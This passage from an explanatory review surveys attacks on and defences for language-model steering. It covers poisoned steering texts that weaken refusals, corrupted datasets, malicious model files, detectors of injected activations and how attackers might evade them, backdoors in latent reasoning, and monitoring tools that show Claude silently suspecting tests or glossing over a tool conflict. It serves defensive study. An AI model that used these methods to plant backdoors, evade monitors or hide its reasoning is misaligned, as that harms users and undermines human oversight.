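On 100 harmful requests, the models complied 20–55% of the time with the altered vectors, which was 19 to 51 percentage points more than with vectors from the original texts at the same strength. Compliance rose most with the lower-case vector on Llama, from 4% to 55%. Three other models judged the answers by majority vote and counted incoherent ones as safe.

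The altered vectors still produced their advertised effects. The share of harmless answers that showed the effect changed by at most 11 percentage points, and the largest changes were improvements. A user who tried the altered Spanish vector on Gemma would have found it worked better than the original. The lower-case vector for Gemma was the exception, as it worked only 14% of the time even with the original texts, so a user who tested it would probably have rejected it anyway.

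The unaltered vectors are a good baseline because they show what ordinary steering does at the same strength. In seven of the eight combinations, the altered vector was about as long as the original, so extra length can't explain the rise. In the eighth, bold type on Llama, the altered vector was 1.78 times as long, which may account for some of its effect.

The study did not test an equal number of arbitrary word swaps, but these would probably have had little effect. The original vectors had cosine similarities between -0.10 and 0.10 with the direction that weakens refusals, while the altered ones reached 0.22 to 0.59. In a space with thousands of dimensions, arbitrary changes are very unlikely to turn a vector that far towards one particular direction.

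The attacker also set the recommended strength to whichever of three values did the most damage while the vector still seemed to work. Users who set their own strength might see a smaller effect.

### What a certificate proves

A certificate from the contributor that the vector came from the published texts doesn't help here, even if the user checks it by repeating the calculation.

In the example with two activations, suppose that raising the first one weakens refusals. The attacker rewords the texts so that the first activation rises by 0.3 for each text with the instruction and falls by 0.3 for each text without it. The averages are now (0.6, 1.1) and (0, 0.3), and the vector is (0.6, 0.8). A user who repeats the calculation also gets (0.6, 0.8), so the certificate is valid. The certificate would reveal a vector made from texts other than the published ones, but in this attack the vector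 does come from the published texts, which the attacker has reworded.

The harm comes from small shifts in the activations that add up across many texts, so a user can read every text without finding a harmful statement. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to look for harmful or tampered entries, it flagged 17 of 960 altered texts and none of the 320 originals. Eleven of the 17 were versions of a single text.

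Rejecting a whole collection because of one flagged text would work better than the 1.8% rate suggests. But the 960 texts came from 24 altered collections, so at least seven collections had no flagged text. An attacker could also run the same check before publishing and replace any text it flagged.

The study didn't include human readers. Some of the swaps were odd, such as "receipt" for "recipe". Someone who compared the altered texts with the originals would notice these at once, but someone who saw only the altered texts might take them for typing errors.

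### Removing the part that weakens refusals

A user can remove the harmful part without knowing which words the attacker changed. Let r be the refusal direction reversed and scaled to length 1. The user subtracts the part of v that points along r, as CAST does with the direction it learns:

v_clean = v − (v · r) r

If v = (0.6, 0.8) and r = (1, 0), then v · r = 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.6. Subtracting 0.6 × (1, 0) from v leaves (0, 0.8), the same vector that the unaltered texts gave. In a real model, the altered words also shift the activations in other directions, and the subtraction does not remove those shifts.

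Across the eight combinations, this defence removed an average of 82% of the gap in harmful compliance between the altered and original vectors. In three combinations, compliance fell to the original level or below. The advertised effect changed by at most 9 points. The defence also made little difference to vectors from unaltered texts, so a user could apply it to every download as a precaution. It requires sets of harmful and harmless requests to find r, and access to the model's activations, which anyone who steers a model already has.

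Aidakhmetov and colleagues then tested an attacker who expects a check on the vector's overlap with r. They repeated the attack on the lower-case vector for Llama, limiting its cosine similarity with r to 0.10. Harmful compliance was 6%, compared with 55% without the limit and 4% with the original texts. Looser limits, up to 0.30, didn't help the attacker much.

This result is less reassuring than it looks, because the attacker was still trying to turn the vector towards r. A better-informed attacker would choose another direction that also weakens refusals. For example, the most damaging of Goodfire's named features on the same Llama model had almost no overlap with the refusal direction.

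Results for unaltered vectors also suggest that the defence can miss a lot. Li and colleagues applied the same subtraction to vectors for traits such as sycophancy, and it reduced the vectors' effects on jailbreak success by only 11–25% on average, depending on the model. They suggest that this may be because models have several refusal directions and because later layers rebuild what the user removed. The subtraction probably worked better on the altered vectors because the attacker had put the harm in the part that the defence removes. It would also miss a hidden purpose unrelated to refusals.

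Xiong and colleagues, who found that honest vectors can accidentally raise jailbreak risk, instead made half of the examples harmful requests paired with refusals. The resulting vector raised the risk less than the ordinary vector did. The model refused 1% of harmless requests with the new vector, compared with 0% with the ordinary one and 2% without steering. A user could add such examples to downloaded text pairs, but nobody has tested whether this would counteract altered pairs.

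The simplest check is to try the steered model on harmful requests as well as harmless ones. A fixed vector has no trigger and pushes the model the same way every time, so the damage is easy to observe. The lowest compliance rate among the altered vectors was 20%. At that rate, ten requests would produce at least one harmful answer about 89% of the time, if each request had the same independent chance. The test would also catch accidental damage, but it covers only the kinds of harm that the user thinks of.

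### Corrupting whole examples

An attacker who contributes only part of a collection can't reword every text in it. In *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) replaced or relabelled whole examples in collections of 800 pairs about behaviours such as seeking power, seeking wealth and coordinating with other AIs. Corrupting up to 10–20% of the pairs usually had little effect on three open models.

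The averages explain why. If someone swaps the labels on a randomly chosen share p of the pairs, each average moves towards the other and the vector becomes, on average,

v′ = (1 − 2p) v

With 20% of the labels swapped, the vector keeps its direction but shrinks to 60% of its original length. With 40% swapped, it shrinks to 20%. The user can mostly make up for the lost length by raising the steering strength.

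Replacing pairs with examples of another behaviour is more dangerous. If u is the vector for the other behaviour, the result is

v′ = (1 − p) v + p u

The intended behaviour weakens a little and the second one appears alongside it. Anderson and colleagues found that such vectors could produce the second behaviour without greatly changing the first, so a user might not notice. The effect was less consistent than expected from the formula, and in some tests on the two larger models the second behaviour didn't appear.

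They also replaced the ordinary average with one that gives less weight to examples far from the centre. This often removed most of the damage, although several other robust averages made almost no difference. The method worked poorly when the two behaviours were similar. When they mixed power-seeking examples into a wealth-seeking collection, the robust average gave less weight to some of the genuine examples and moved the vector closer to power-seeking.

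These results don't mean that altering 4–6% of the words in a collection is harmless. The attack by Aidakhmetov and colleagues made about 120 edits on average, with no more than five per text, so it must have altered at least 24 of the 40 texts on average. A robust average relies on most examples being unaltered, so it would probably not help against such an attack.

### Eight steering libraries

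In *Steering for Safety, Hijacking for Profit*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited eight open-source libraries that load and apply steering files. None checked a digital signature or a hash, so users can't tell who published a file or whether anyone has changed it since. All eight let a steering file read and change the activations at any layer, with no limit on strength.

| Library | File format | Can run code on loading | Can access the user's files |
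|---|---|---|---|
| steering-vectors | pickle | Yes | Yes |
| repeng | GGUF | No | Yes |
| pyreft | pickle | Yes | Yes |
| vLLM-Lens | JSON or pickle | Yes | Yes |
| EasySteer | GGUF or JSON | Yes | Yes |
| llama.cpp | GGUF | No | No |
| rotalabs-steer | JSON and PyTorch | No | Yes |
| IBM activation-steering | JSON | No | Yes |

Pickle is a Python file format that can execute commands when a program opens the file, so a malicious pickle file can expose the user's whole computer even if it doesn't steer the model. Yan and colleagues attribute all four cases of code execution to pickle, but they list EasySteer's formats as GGUF and JSON, so the EasySteer case needs another explanation.

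A steering library has to be able to change the model's activations, but it could still confine each vector to the layer it was made for and cap its strength. The audit also found no logs of what a steering file does while the model runs, and no monitoring for unusual activations. Logs would help most after an incident, when a user wants to know which vector was active.

Signatures and hashes would stop someone from replacing a trusted contributor's file. Like the certificate, though, they would not reveal changes the contributor made to the texts before signing them, because the signature would be genuine and the hash would match.

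Yan and colleagues built a demonstration plugin that strengthened refusals as advertised but also promoted a chosen brand. With the plugin, five open models mentioned the brand in 62–100% of answers to neutral shopping questions, compared with 4–60% without it. The plugin chose between vectors based on the request, so a library that accepted only a single fixed vector would have blocked it.

They also propose a defence called Scrubbing, which suppresses unusual changes to the activations while the model runs. They report that it reduced the attack's success rate by 80%, but they give no table of results and don't name the models or brands. The figure is hard to interpret because models mention well-known brands even without the attack. On Qwen2.5-7B, for instance, the plugin raised mentions of Nike from 60% to 84% of answers. Reducing 84% by 80% would leave about 17%, so the model would mention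 Nike much less often than it did without the plugin. A successful defence would return the rate to about 60% and preserve the intended steering, but the paper doesn't report whether the stronger refusals remained.

### Labels and caution

A label such as "bullet points" probably makes users less careful. Someone who downloads a vector for formatting will check the formatting and has no obvious reason to ask the model for help with a crime. No study has measured this effect. Researchers could measure it by giving two groups the same altered vector, labelled "bullet points" for one group and "vector 17" for the other, and counting how many people in each group test it on harmful requests.

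The label on a steering file can help an attacker only if the user trusts it. Familiar names attract downloads. Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, reports that fake copies of Alibaba's Qwen2 model on Hugging Face mined cryptocurrency for the attacker, and that one of the most popular fakes contained no neural network.

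Readable texts could have a similar effect if users take 40 ordinary sentences as proof that a vector is safe. Publishing the texts is still better than publishing the vector alone, because users can then check that the two match and compute a new vector for a different model. The attacker tuned the altered words to one model's activations, and nobody has tested whether they would weaken refusals in another model.

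### Adapters and whole models

A downloaded model or adapter (a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour) carries at least as much risk as a shared steering file. Yan and colleagues cite *JailbreakLoRA*, in which Wei and colleagues warn that adapters from sharing sites may be unsafe. They also cite Yin and colleagues, who turn a steering vector into a weight change that takes effect only when a trigger is present. A model altered this way could pass a test with harmful requests that would expose a fixed vector.

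TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* (November 2026) describes how Microsoft researchers planted a backdoor in an AI agent by changing a handful of neurons. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, November 2026) warns that poisoned datasets and model files can lead coding agents to run an attacker's commands.

Whole models are also harder to inspect than steering files, because nobody can recompute their weights from 40 short texts. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues) counts over 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has removed the refusal direction. Individuals upload most of them, and some have millions of downloads. They all differ from the original models by design, so comparing the weights wouldn't reveal whether someone had also added a backdoor.

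Harabor and colleagues tried to switch off known backdoors in 16 models by steering. A direction meant to detect such backdoors worked no better than random directions. One computed from the trigger worked better, but a user wouldn't know the trigger.

### Real incidents

There appear to be no public reports of an attack that used a steering vector or a collection of steering texts. The nearest documented case involves whole models. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face, which found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads in total. The number of victims may be lower than the title suggests, since a download doesn't show that the malware ran.

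In the main campaign, the attacker hid a program for controlling Windows computers in GGUF files, the format that llama.cpp and repeng use for steering vectors. The attacker later altered the models to print the command that unpacks the program. A format that can't run code when loaded is safer than pickle, but it can still carry malware that a user might be persuaded to start.

The lack of reported attacks is only weak evidence that none has happened. Few people share steering files, so attackers have had little reason to target them. A malware scan would also miss a poisoned steering vector because, like any other steering vector, it contains only numbers.

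## Models trained to notice changes to their own activations

A company that sells steering can't forbid changes to a model's activations, because those changes are the product, but it can try to make tampering visible. This is called tamper evidence, the part of tamper resistance that reveals changes without preventing them. One proposal is to train the steered model itself to report when someone has added a vector to its activations.

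### Training a model to report steering

Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, trained seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to notice changes to their own activations. They made a vector for each of 500 concepts by taking the activations for a prompt about the concept and subtracting the average for 152 everyday words such as "table". During training, they added one of these vectors about two thirds of the way through the model's layers and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. The correct answer named the concept.

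In other examples they added nothing or a random vector, and the correct answer was that there was no injected thought. Some prompts named the wrong concept, so a model couldn't succeed by repeating the question. The researchers then tested the models on 121 new concepts.

| Model | Detected before training | Detected after training | Concept named correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 71.2% |
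| QwQ 32B | 5.8% | 94.8% | 70.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 78.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.7% | 86.9% | 68.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6% | 85.5% | 71.4% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 38.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 29.1% |

None of the trained models raised a false alarm in this test. But the paper lists only 125 trials without a vector, so the true rate could be as high as 2.4%. In a separate test, Gemma 2 9B raised false alarms 4–6% of the time. Even a 1% rate would be a problem for a busy service. If someone tampered with one conversation in 10,000, the service would get about 100 false alarms for each conversation that was tampered with.

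Detection also depends on how hard the attacker pushes. On Gemma 2 9B it rose from 0% at a strength of 0.5 to 56% at 1 and 94% at 2. Rivera and Africa explain this jump with the standard theory of signal detection. Let x be the activations, μ their usual average for the prompt and v the added vector. If the activations normally vary by the same amount σ in every direction, the best detector computes

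s = v · (x − μ)

and adding v at strength α shifts s by d standard deviations, where

d = α‖v‖ / σ

If the variation follows a bell curve and the threshold allows 1% false alarms, the detector catches 9% of injections at d = 1, 37% at d = 2 and 95% at d = 4. An attacker can stay below the threshold with a weak push, but a weak push also changes the model's behaviour less. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which used this kind of training to check its own measurements, reports a d of 5.15 on new directions.

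### Directions the models missed

Rivera and Africa also computed concept vectors by other methods, scaled them to the same average length and tried them on Gemma 2 9B.

| How the vector was made | Cosine similarity with the training method | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between averages (training method) | 1.00 | 89% |
| Difference between geometric medians | 0.94 | 96% |
| Logistic regression | 0.86 | 91% |
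| Ridge regression | 0.70 | 64% |
| Main direction of variation | 0.29 | 1% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.24 | 9% |
| Random direction | 0.00 | 0% |

The model had learned to recognise a family of directions, not to detect unusual activations in general. An attacker could therefore try to evade detection with a method that produces vectors outside that family. Those vectors would also have to steer the model effectively, but this test measured only detection.

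The 0% for random directions is expected because training had taught the models to answer "no" when the vector was random. That training suits a model meant to report concepts, but it is a poor choice for security. In Korznikov and colleagues' tests, random directions weakened refusals about as much as named features did, so an attacker who expects this kind of detector has reason to prefer a direction with no meaning. Legibility helps the defender here because the models are trained to report directions that represent concepts. Training them to report random vectors as well might fix this weakness, though perhaps with more false alarms.

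### More compliance after training

The training also weakened the models' refusals. Rivera and Africa tested Qwen 2.5 32B on 100 harmful requests before and after the training, while steering it with a vector made by contrasting compliance with refusal.

| Steering strength | Complied before training | Complied after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 23% |
| 4 | 2% | 34% |
| 8 | 4% | 37% |
| 16 | 13% | 49% |
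| 32 | 19% | 55% |

Most of the gap appeared without any steering, so most of the damage came from the training. Even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals, so training another copy only on ordinary instructions would show how much of the damage comes from learning to detect vectors.

Another test, on five models, used a vector that favoured a particular wrong answer to a factual question. After detection training, all five gave that answer more often, by 4 to 25 percentage points. Part of the increase comes from the scoring, which counted incoherent answers as failed steering. At the highest steering strength, 55% of Qwen 2.5 32B's answers were incoherent before detection training, while the trained models stayed fluent and gave the attacker's answer.

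General ability also declined, most sharply in Gemma 2 9B, whose score on school mathematics fell from 83% to 13%. When Rivera and Africa applied the trained changes at half strength, the score recovered to 78% but detection dropped to 43%.

### Why noticing isn't resisting

In Gemma 2 9B, vectors for different concepts gradually turned towards one shared direction as they passed through the later layers, and this direction made the model more likely to answer "yes, I detect something". This process does not remove the added vector, which keeps influencing everything else the model writes. To resist it, the model would also have to cancel the vector or stop answering.

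Software around the model could act on the report instead, by sending the detection question alongside each request and withholding the response if the model's answer to that question is yes. The test with harmful requests measured only compliance, so it doesn't show how often this would have worked.

An attacker who can change a model's activations can also change the ones that produce its report. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), a study of models that process images, added a direction that raised the rate of false reports of injected concepts to 83% under one prompt. An attacker could look for a direction that suppresses true reports.

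Models sometimes resist steering without anyone asking them about it. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked ordinary "explain how" questions while amplifying a feature unrelated to the question. In 3.8% of its answers, Llama 3.3 70B drifted off topic, wrote something like "wait, that's not right" and then gave a better answer, even though the steering continued. Four smaller models did this less than 1% of the time. Telling Llama 3.3 70B to watch for digressions raised its rate to 14.8%. Fine-tuning an 8B model on examples of self-correction made it try to correct itself more often, but its attempts were no more likely to succeed.

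Much of this self-correction seems to come from the model reading its own text. When McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered model an off-topic opening, it corrected itself more often than the steered model did. A vector that weakens refusals can leave the text fluent and on topic, with no obvious digression to correct. McKenzie and colleagues also note that a model can't distinguish hostile steering from helpful steering, so stronger resistance could block steering that operators use for safety.

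### Claude models without special training

Some models can report an injected concept without training for the task. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic told Claude models that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into their activations, then asked whether they detected one. At the best injection layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept in about 20% of trials. The released Claude models produced no false positives in 100 trials without an injection.

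To check whether the vectors just made the model more likely to say yes, Lindsey injected them while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no. The rate of yes answers didn't rise. He also tried random directions, as a baseline without readable meaning, and Claude detected them in only 9 of 100 trials, even at four times the strength that worked for concepts. However, reversed concept vectors, which have no obvious meaning either, worked about as well as the originals. Detection therefore doesn't require a readable meaning. It may be enough that the vector lies along a line the model already uses, in either direction.

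These rates are too low for a security alarm, and the prompt told the model what to look for. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested it had noticed the injection.

In another experiment he forced Claude to say an out-of-place word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to. Claude usually called the word an accident. When he also added the vector for "bread" to the activations from before the word appeared, Claude more often said it had meant the word, sometimes inventing a reason. Models often fail to disclose inserted reasoning even when an attacker has changed only the text. An attacker who could also change the activations might get the model to claim the inserted reasoning as its own.

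### Replications and false alarms

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models. At the best layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection 54% of the time and Llama 3.1 405B 32%, excluding incoherent answers. Qwen raised no false alarms in 30 trials, and Llama raised none in 50. But neither model named the right concept more than 14% of the time at any layer, and three quarters of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple". The models seem to detect a change without being able to identify it.

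Steering also made Qwen agree to some absurd suggestions. At one of the better settings, it said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. It reported injections at the same layer more often than that, so Lederman and Mahowald conclude that part of the effect is real. In small models, a general shift towards "yes" may explain the whole effect, as *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found for Llama 3.1 8B. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) reached a similar conclusion about the yes-or-no question, although the same model could often tell which of two sentences had received the stronger injection.

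Other studies suggest that models detect more than they report. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) raised a Qwen model's detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9% by giving it a document arguing that AI introspection is possible. False alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), removing the refusal direction from Gemma 3 27B raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. No provider would disable refusals to improve detection, but in the same study a single trained vector raised detection by 75 percentage points without increasing false alarms. Training a vector could take less compute than retraining a whole model, and could be a practical alternative if it does not weaken refusals as Rivera and Africa's training did.

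*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) makes the most serious criticism of using models' self-reports to detect tampering. It added trials in which a prompt told the model to be obsessed with a concept, but nobody altered its activations. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had passed the original test, often reported these prompts as injections. They still failed to distinguish prompts from injections when they could also choose "manipulated by the text". Singh and colleagues argue that the models notice that something is unusual, not that someone has altered their activations. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) replies that noticing an internal change can still count as introspection. Whether or not it does, the confusion is a serious problem for detecting tampering, because any user could trigger a false report with a strange prompt.

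### Checks that don't ask the model

The software that applies steering can record every vector, its strength and the account that requested it. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a tamper-evident ledger for events such as fine-tuning and deployment, which could also record steering. Such a log would identify a customer who misuses an editing service, whichever steering direction they chose, but not an intruder who changes the activations without using that software.

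An independent check is to compare the provider's output with a trusted run of the same model on the same text without steering. The two may not match exactly even without steering, because rounding differs slightly between runs. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) use the same random seed for both runs, after which more than 98% of tokens match. For each token, they measure how far the provider's choice scored below the trusted run's top choice. Suppose the trusted run scores a refusing first word at 5.3, including the shared random noise, and a complying word at 2.5. If the provider's answer starts with the complying word, the gap is 2.8. Rounding normally changes the choice only when two scores are almost equal, so it is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

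Karvonen and colleagues tested reduced numerical precision, sampling errors and simulated bugs, but not steering. Their method would probably catch steering, because a vector strong enough to change the model's behaviour should alter the totals by more than rounding does. They also describe a check that compares compressed activations and needs far fewer tokens. A dishonest provider could defeat this check by generating the answer with steering, then running the unsteered model over the finished text and submitting those activations.

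Both versions require the weights, the full prompt and a trusted machine, none of which customers of a closed model have. *IMMACULATE* (2026) has the provider commit to a model in advance and prove on request that randomly chosen answers were computed with it. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes proofs that reveal neither the weights nor hidden prompts. By default, though, the guarantee covers only cheating that affects at least half of the computation or half of the tokens. Adding a vector at one layer changes very little of the computation, so the guarantee probably wouldn't cover it.

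| Attacker | Asking a trained model | Log of interventions | Unsteered rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer misusing an editing service | Reports steering that the provider already knows about | Identifies the account and vector | Shows a difference that the provider expects |
| Intruder bypassing the steering software | Works for strong, familiar directions | Misses it | Probably catches it |
| Provider steering in secret | Provider can suppress the report | Provider controls the log | Works if outsiders have the weights, prompt and seed |
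| Person running their own copy | No protection | No protection | No protection |

A failed comparison doesn't identify the cause. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) points out that a different model version or a hidden prompt can also change behaviour. If a model reliably named the added concept, an investigator would have a better lead.

None of these checks would expose a poisoned vector like those in *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface*. The user applies the vector on purpose, so the log records an authorised change. The model's report and the rerun show only that steering is on.

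## Reasoning in vectors, and translating vectors into text

A model that uses latent reasoning feeds lists of numbers back into itself instead of words, so it has no written trace for anyone to read, reword or imitate. Such models can still carry backdoors, with success rates close to 100%. This is partial evidence against the idea that models are vulnerable because their intermediate steps are readable.

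### Feeding vectors back

An ordinary language model picks each token using the activations in its last layer, h. The software then looks up the list of numbers that represents the token (its embedding) and feeds that list in as the next input. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, skipped the token. Their method, Coconut, feeds h itself back in:

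Reasoning in words: h → token → embedding → next input

Latent reasoning: h → next input

Training starts with written solutions, then replaces the first step with one or more vectors, then the first two steps, and so on. The vectors don't have to restate the steps they replace, because training rewards the model only for predicting the remaining text.

On logic puzzles that required searching through many linked statements, a small GPT-2 model was more accurate with Coconut than when it reasoned in words. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues think this is because a vector can represent several possible next steps at once, while a word commits the model to one. However, *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) notes that committing to a token makes precise calculation possible, though it risks an early mistake.

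A vector can also hold far more information than a token. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, so each one can carry at most about 16 bits. Its vectors have 768 entries of 16 bits each, or 12,288 bits in total, although the model probably uses only a small part of that. This could affect security, because picking a token discards any disturbance too small to change the choice, while a vector passes it on to the next step. Written reasoning seemed to protect the model that Yang and colleagues steered, since steering worked less often when the original trace stayed in place.

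Latent reasoning was still a research technique in 2026. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) studied models with up to 4 billion parameters, and Parekh (2026) wrote in *Thinking Wrong in Silence* in April that no commercial system used it. Ordinary models can also reason without writing, in the calculations between one token and the next. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words.

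### Backdoors without words

Parekh planted backdoors in latent reasoning models with an attack called ThoughtSteer. The attacker controls the whole training process and publishes the model. When a trigger appears in the question, the model gives a wrong answer that the attacker chose.

The study covered two kinds of logic puzzle and a set of school mathematics problems. Besides Coconut, it used CODI and SimCoT, two methods that learn the vectors from a version of the model that reasons in words. The success rate includes only questions that the model answers correctly without the trigger.

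| Model | Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut, 124 million parameters | True-or-false logic | 100% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Coconut, 124 million parameters | Multiple-choice logic | 99.5% | 98.5% | 100% |
| SimCoT, 1 billion | Mathematics | 34.0% | 34.0% | 100% |
| SimCoT, 3 billion | Mathematics | 50.0% | 50.5% | 99.7% |
| CODI, 1 billion | Mathematics | 46.0% | 33.5% | 98.5% |

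In the first four rows, a user who tested the model on ordinary questions would notice nothing wrong. The last row, from an appendix, shows a 12.5-point drop in accuracy, which doesn't fit the paper's general claim that accuracy stays close to normal. The training procedure for CODI differed somewhat, which may explain part of the drop.

Parekh didn't attack a model that reasons in words, so the study can't show whether unreadable reasoning made the backdoor easier or harder to plant. High success rates aren't unique to latent reasoning, since the paper cites an earlier attack on readable reasoning that succeeded up to 97% of the time on GPT-4. A fair test would be to train the same Llama model to reason in words, with the same trigger and altered examples, and compare success rates. Researchers should also record how often someone reading the traces notices something wrong, because the model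 might write a false step, or reason correctly and then give an answer that contradicts its reasoning.

### Checks that still work

Several of Parekh's results are evidence against the paper's claim that latent reasoning is structurally impossible to monitor. A simple classifier trained on vectors from questions with and without the trigger told the two apart perfectly, even from the first reasoning step alone. Training the classifier requires examples of the trigger, which a defender normally wouldn't have.

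The paper reports that detection without such examples fails on the 3-billion-parameter model. It measures detection by the chance that a random question with the trigger gets a higher suspicion score than a random question without it, so guessing gives 0.5. A method based on each vector's distance from the average scored 0.001, meaning that nearly every triggered question got a lower suspicion score than nearly every clean one. The paper describes this result as near chance, but reversing the score would give 0.999. A defender who had never seen the trigger might not know to reverse it, but could look for vectors unusually close to the average as well as those unusually far away. On the small Coconut model, a different method that groups similar vectors scored 0.555, which is close to guessing.

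The attack measurably changes the trigger's embedding, so anyone who has the weights can also look for the trigger by comparing each word's embedding with the one in the original model. The paper assumes that defenders see only inputs and outputs. That assumption fits customers of a service built on the poisoned model better than it fits the developers who downloaded the model.

Retraining on 9,000 clean examples at the usual settings left the attack at least 99% effective. The most aggressive setting removed it completely, and the model still answered all 100 clean test questions correctly.

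However, inspecting the vectors one at a time could mislead a defender. The calculation that normally picks the next token can also show which words a reasoning vector favours. On the multiple-choice puzzles, every vector favoured the correct answer when examined alone, yet the model gave the wrong one. In a plain-language summary, also called *Thinking Wrong in Silence*, Parekh says the attack is a reason to develop checks on the whole sequence of vectors, not to abandon latent reasoning.

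### What unreadable steps prevent

Reasoning steps that people can't read are also harder for attackers to forge. Forged reasoning works because a model's trace and a web page are both text, but nobody can put a reasoning vector on a web page. Someone could still write a passage that sounds like reasoning, but a model that had always reasoned in vectors should be less likely to mistake it for its own. The protection is probably incomplete, since forgeries also worked on Kimi-K2-Instruct, which writes no trace. Coconut models can also switch between vectors and words, and attackers could still imitate the written part.

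Without named concepts, an attacker who lacks the weights has to find a useful change by trial and error, which takes time and may attract attention. Names matter much less to someone who has the weights or can change the activations directly. Unreadable steps therefore protect mainly against people who can only send text, though these are by far the most numerous attackers.

Reasoning in vectors makes a model harder for everyone to oversee. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Good monitoring can catch mistakes and unauthorised actions in time for automatic safeguards or a human reviewer to intervene. The institute warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could become less effective as AI develops.

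If a model reasoned only in vectors, investigators could still examine its actions and answers, but they would have no written reasons for them. Lindsey says that inquiries into misbehaviour by Claude and other systems often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted. If someone successfully attacked a model that reasoned only in vectors, investigators would have less evidence of how it happened.

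### Asking questions about activations

Another approach leaves the model's reasoning as it is and has a second model translate the first model's activations into English. The translation is read-only, because the first model doesn't use it and editing it doesn't affect that model's output. In a concept bottleneck or a reasoning trace, by contrast, the model reaches its answer using the same scores or text that people read.

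Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained copies of four language models to answer questions about the original's activations. An investigator might record the activations while a model reads a film review, then ask the copy whether the review is positive. The copy, called an activation oracle, receives each recorded vector v as an addition to its own activations h:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ v / ‖v‖

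This is the steering formula with the strength set to the length of h, but applied to the oracle instead of the model under investigation.

The researchers trained the oracles on about a million examples, which included questions about a chatbot's hidden instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests for the words just before or after the recorded activations. They then tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. In one test, 20 models gave hints about a secret word but never said it. The oracle identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that examined a model's internals. In another test, it identified a hidden instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52%.

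An oracle can score well without detecting a model's internal reasoning. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that it may just reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and give an answer that anyone could work out from the transcript.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues tested for this by training models on biographies of 100 invented people, then recording their activations on a prompt that contained only a person's name. The oracles had to supply facts such as the person's favourite food, which they couldn't get by reconstructing the prompt. On the open models, they were right about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% without oracle training. On Claude Haiku 3.5, they were right 35% of the time. So oracles can recover some information that isn't in the prompt, but not reliably. Their answers are also often guesses, and don't indicate uncertainty.

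### Translating without a question

An oracle can only answer the question that someone thinks to ask, and the question may suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed a method at Anthropic that needs no question. One copy of the model, the verbaliser V, turns a list of activations h into a few short passages of text. A second copy, the reconstructor R, sees only the text and tries to recover h. Training adjusts both to make the average error small:

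L = average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

The researchers report the result as the share of variation that the text preserves:

1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always guessed h̄ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The finished translators scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

Text can do well on this error measure without being true, or even being in English. The two copies could develop a private code, and in some early runs the text became garbled while the score rose. The researchers reduced this risk by first training both copies on summaries written by Claude and penalising drift during the main training. They then checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the finished explanations, reordering them or translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning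 of the words.

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave it an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a tool rigged to return 492. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool and then relied on that answer. A separate method, which estimates how much each feature influenced the output, supported this account.

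The explanations can also reveal suspicions that a model doesn't write down. In 10 of 16 evaluations, the explanations for more than 5% of transcripts indicated that Claude suspected a test. In seven of those 10, Claude never wrote that it suspected one. For comparison, the method flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, both of which were about designing evaluations.

### How often the translation is wrong

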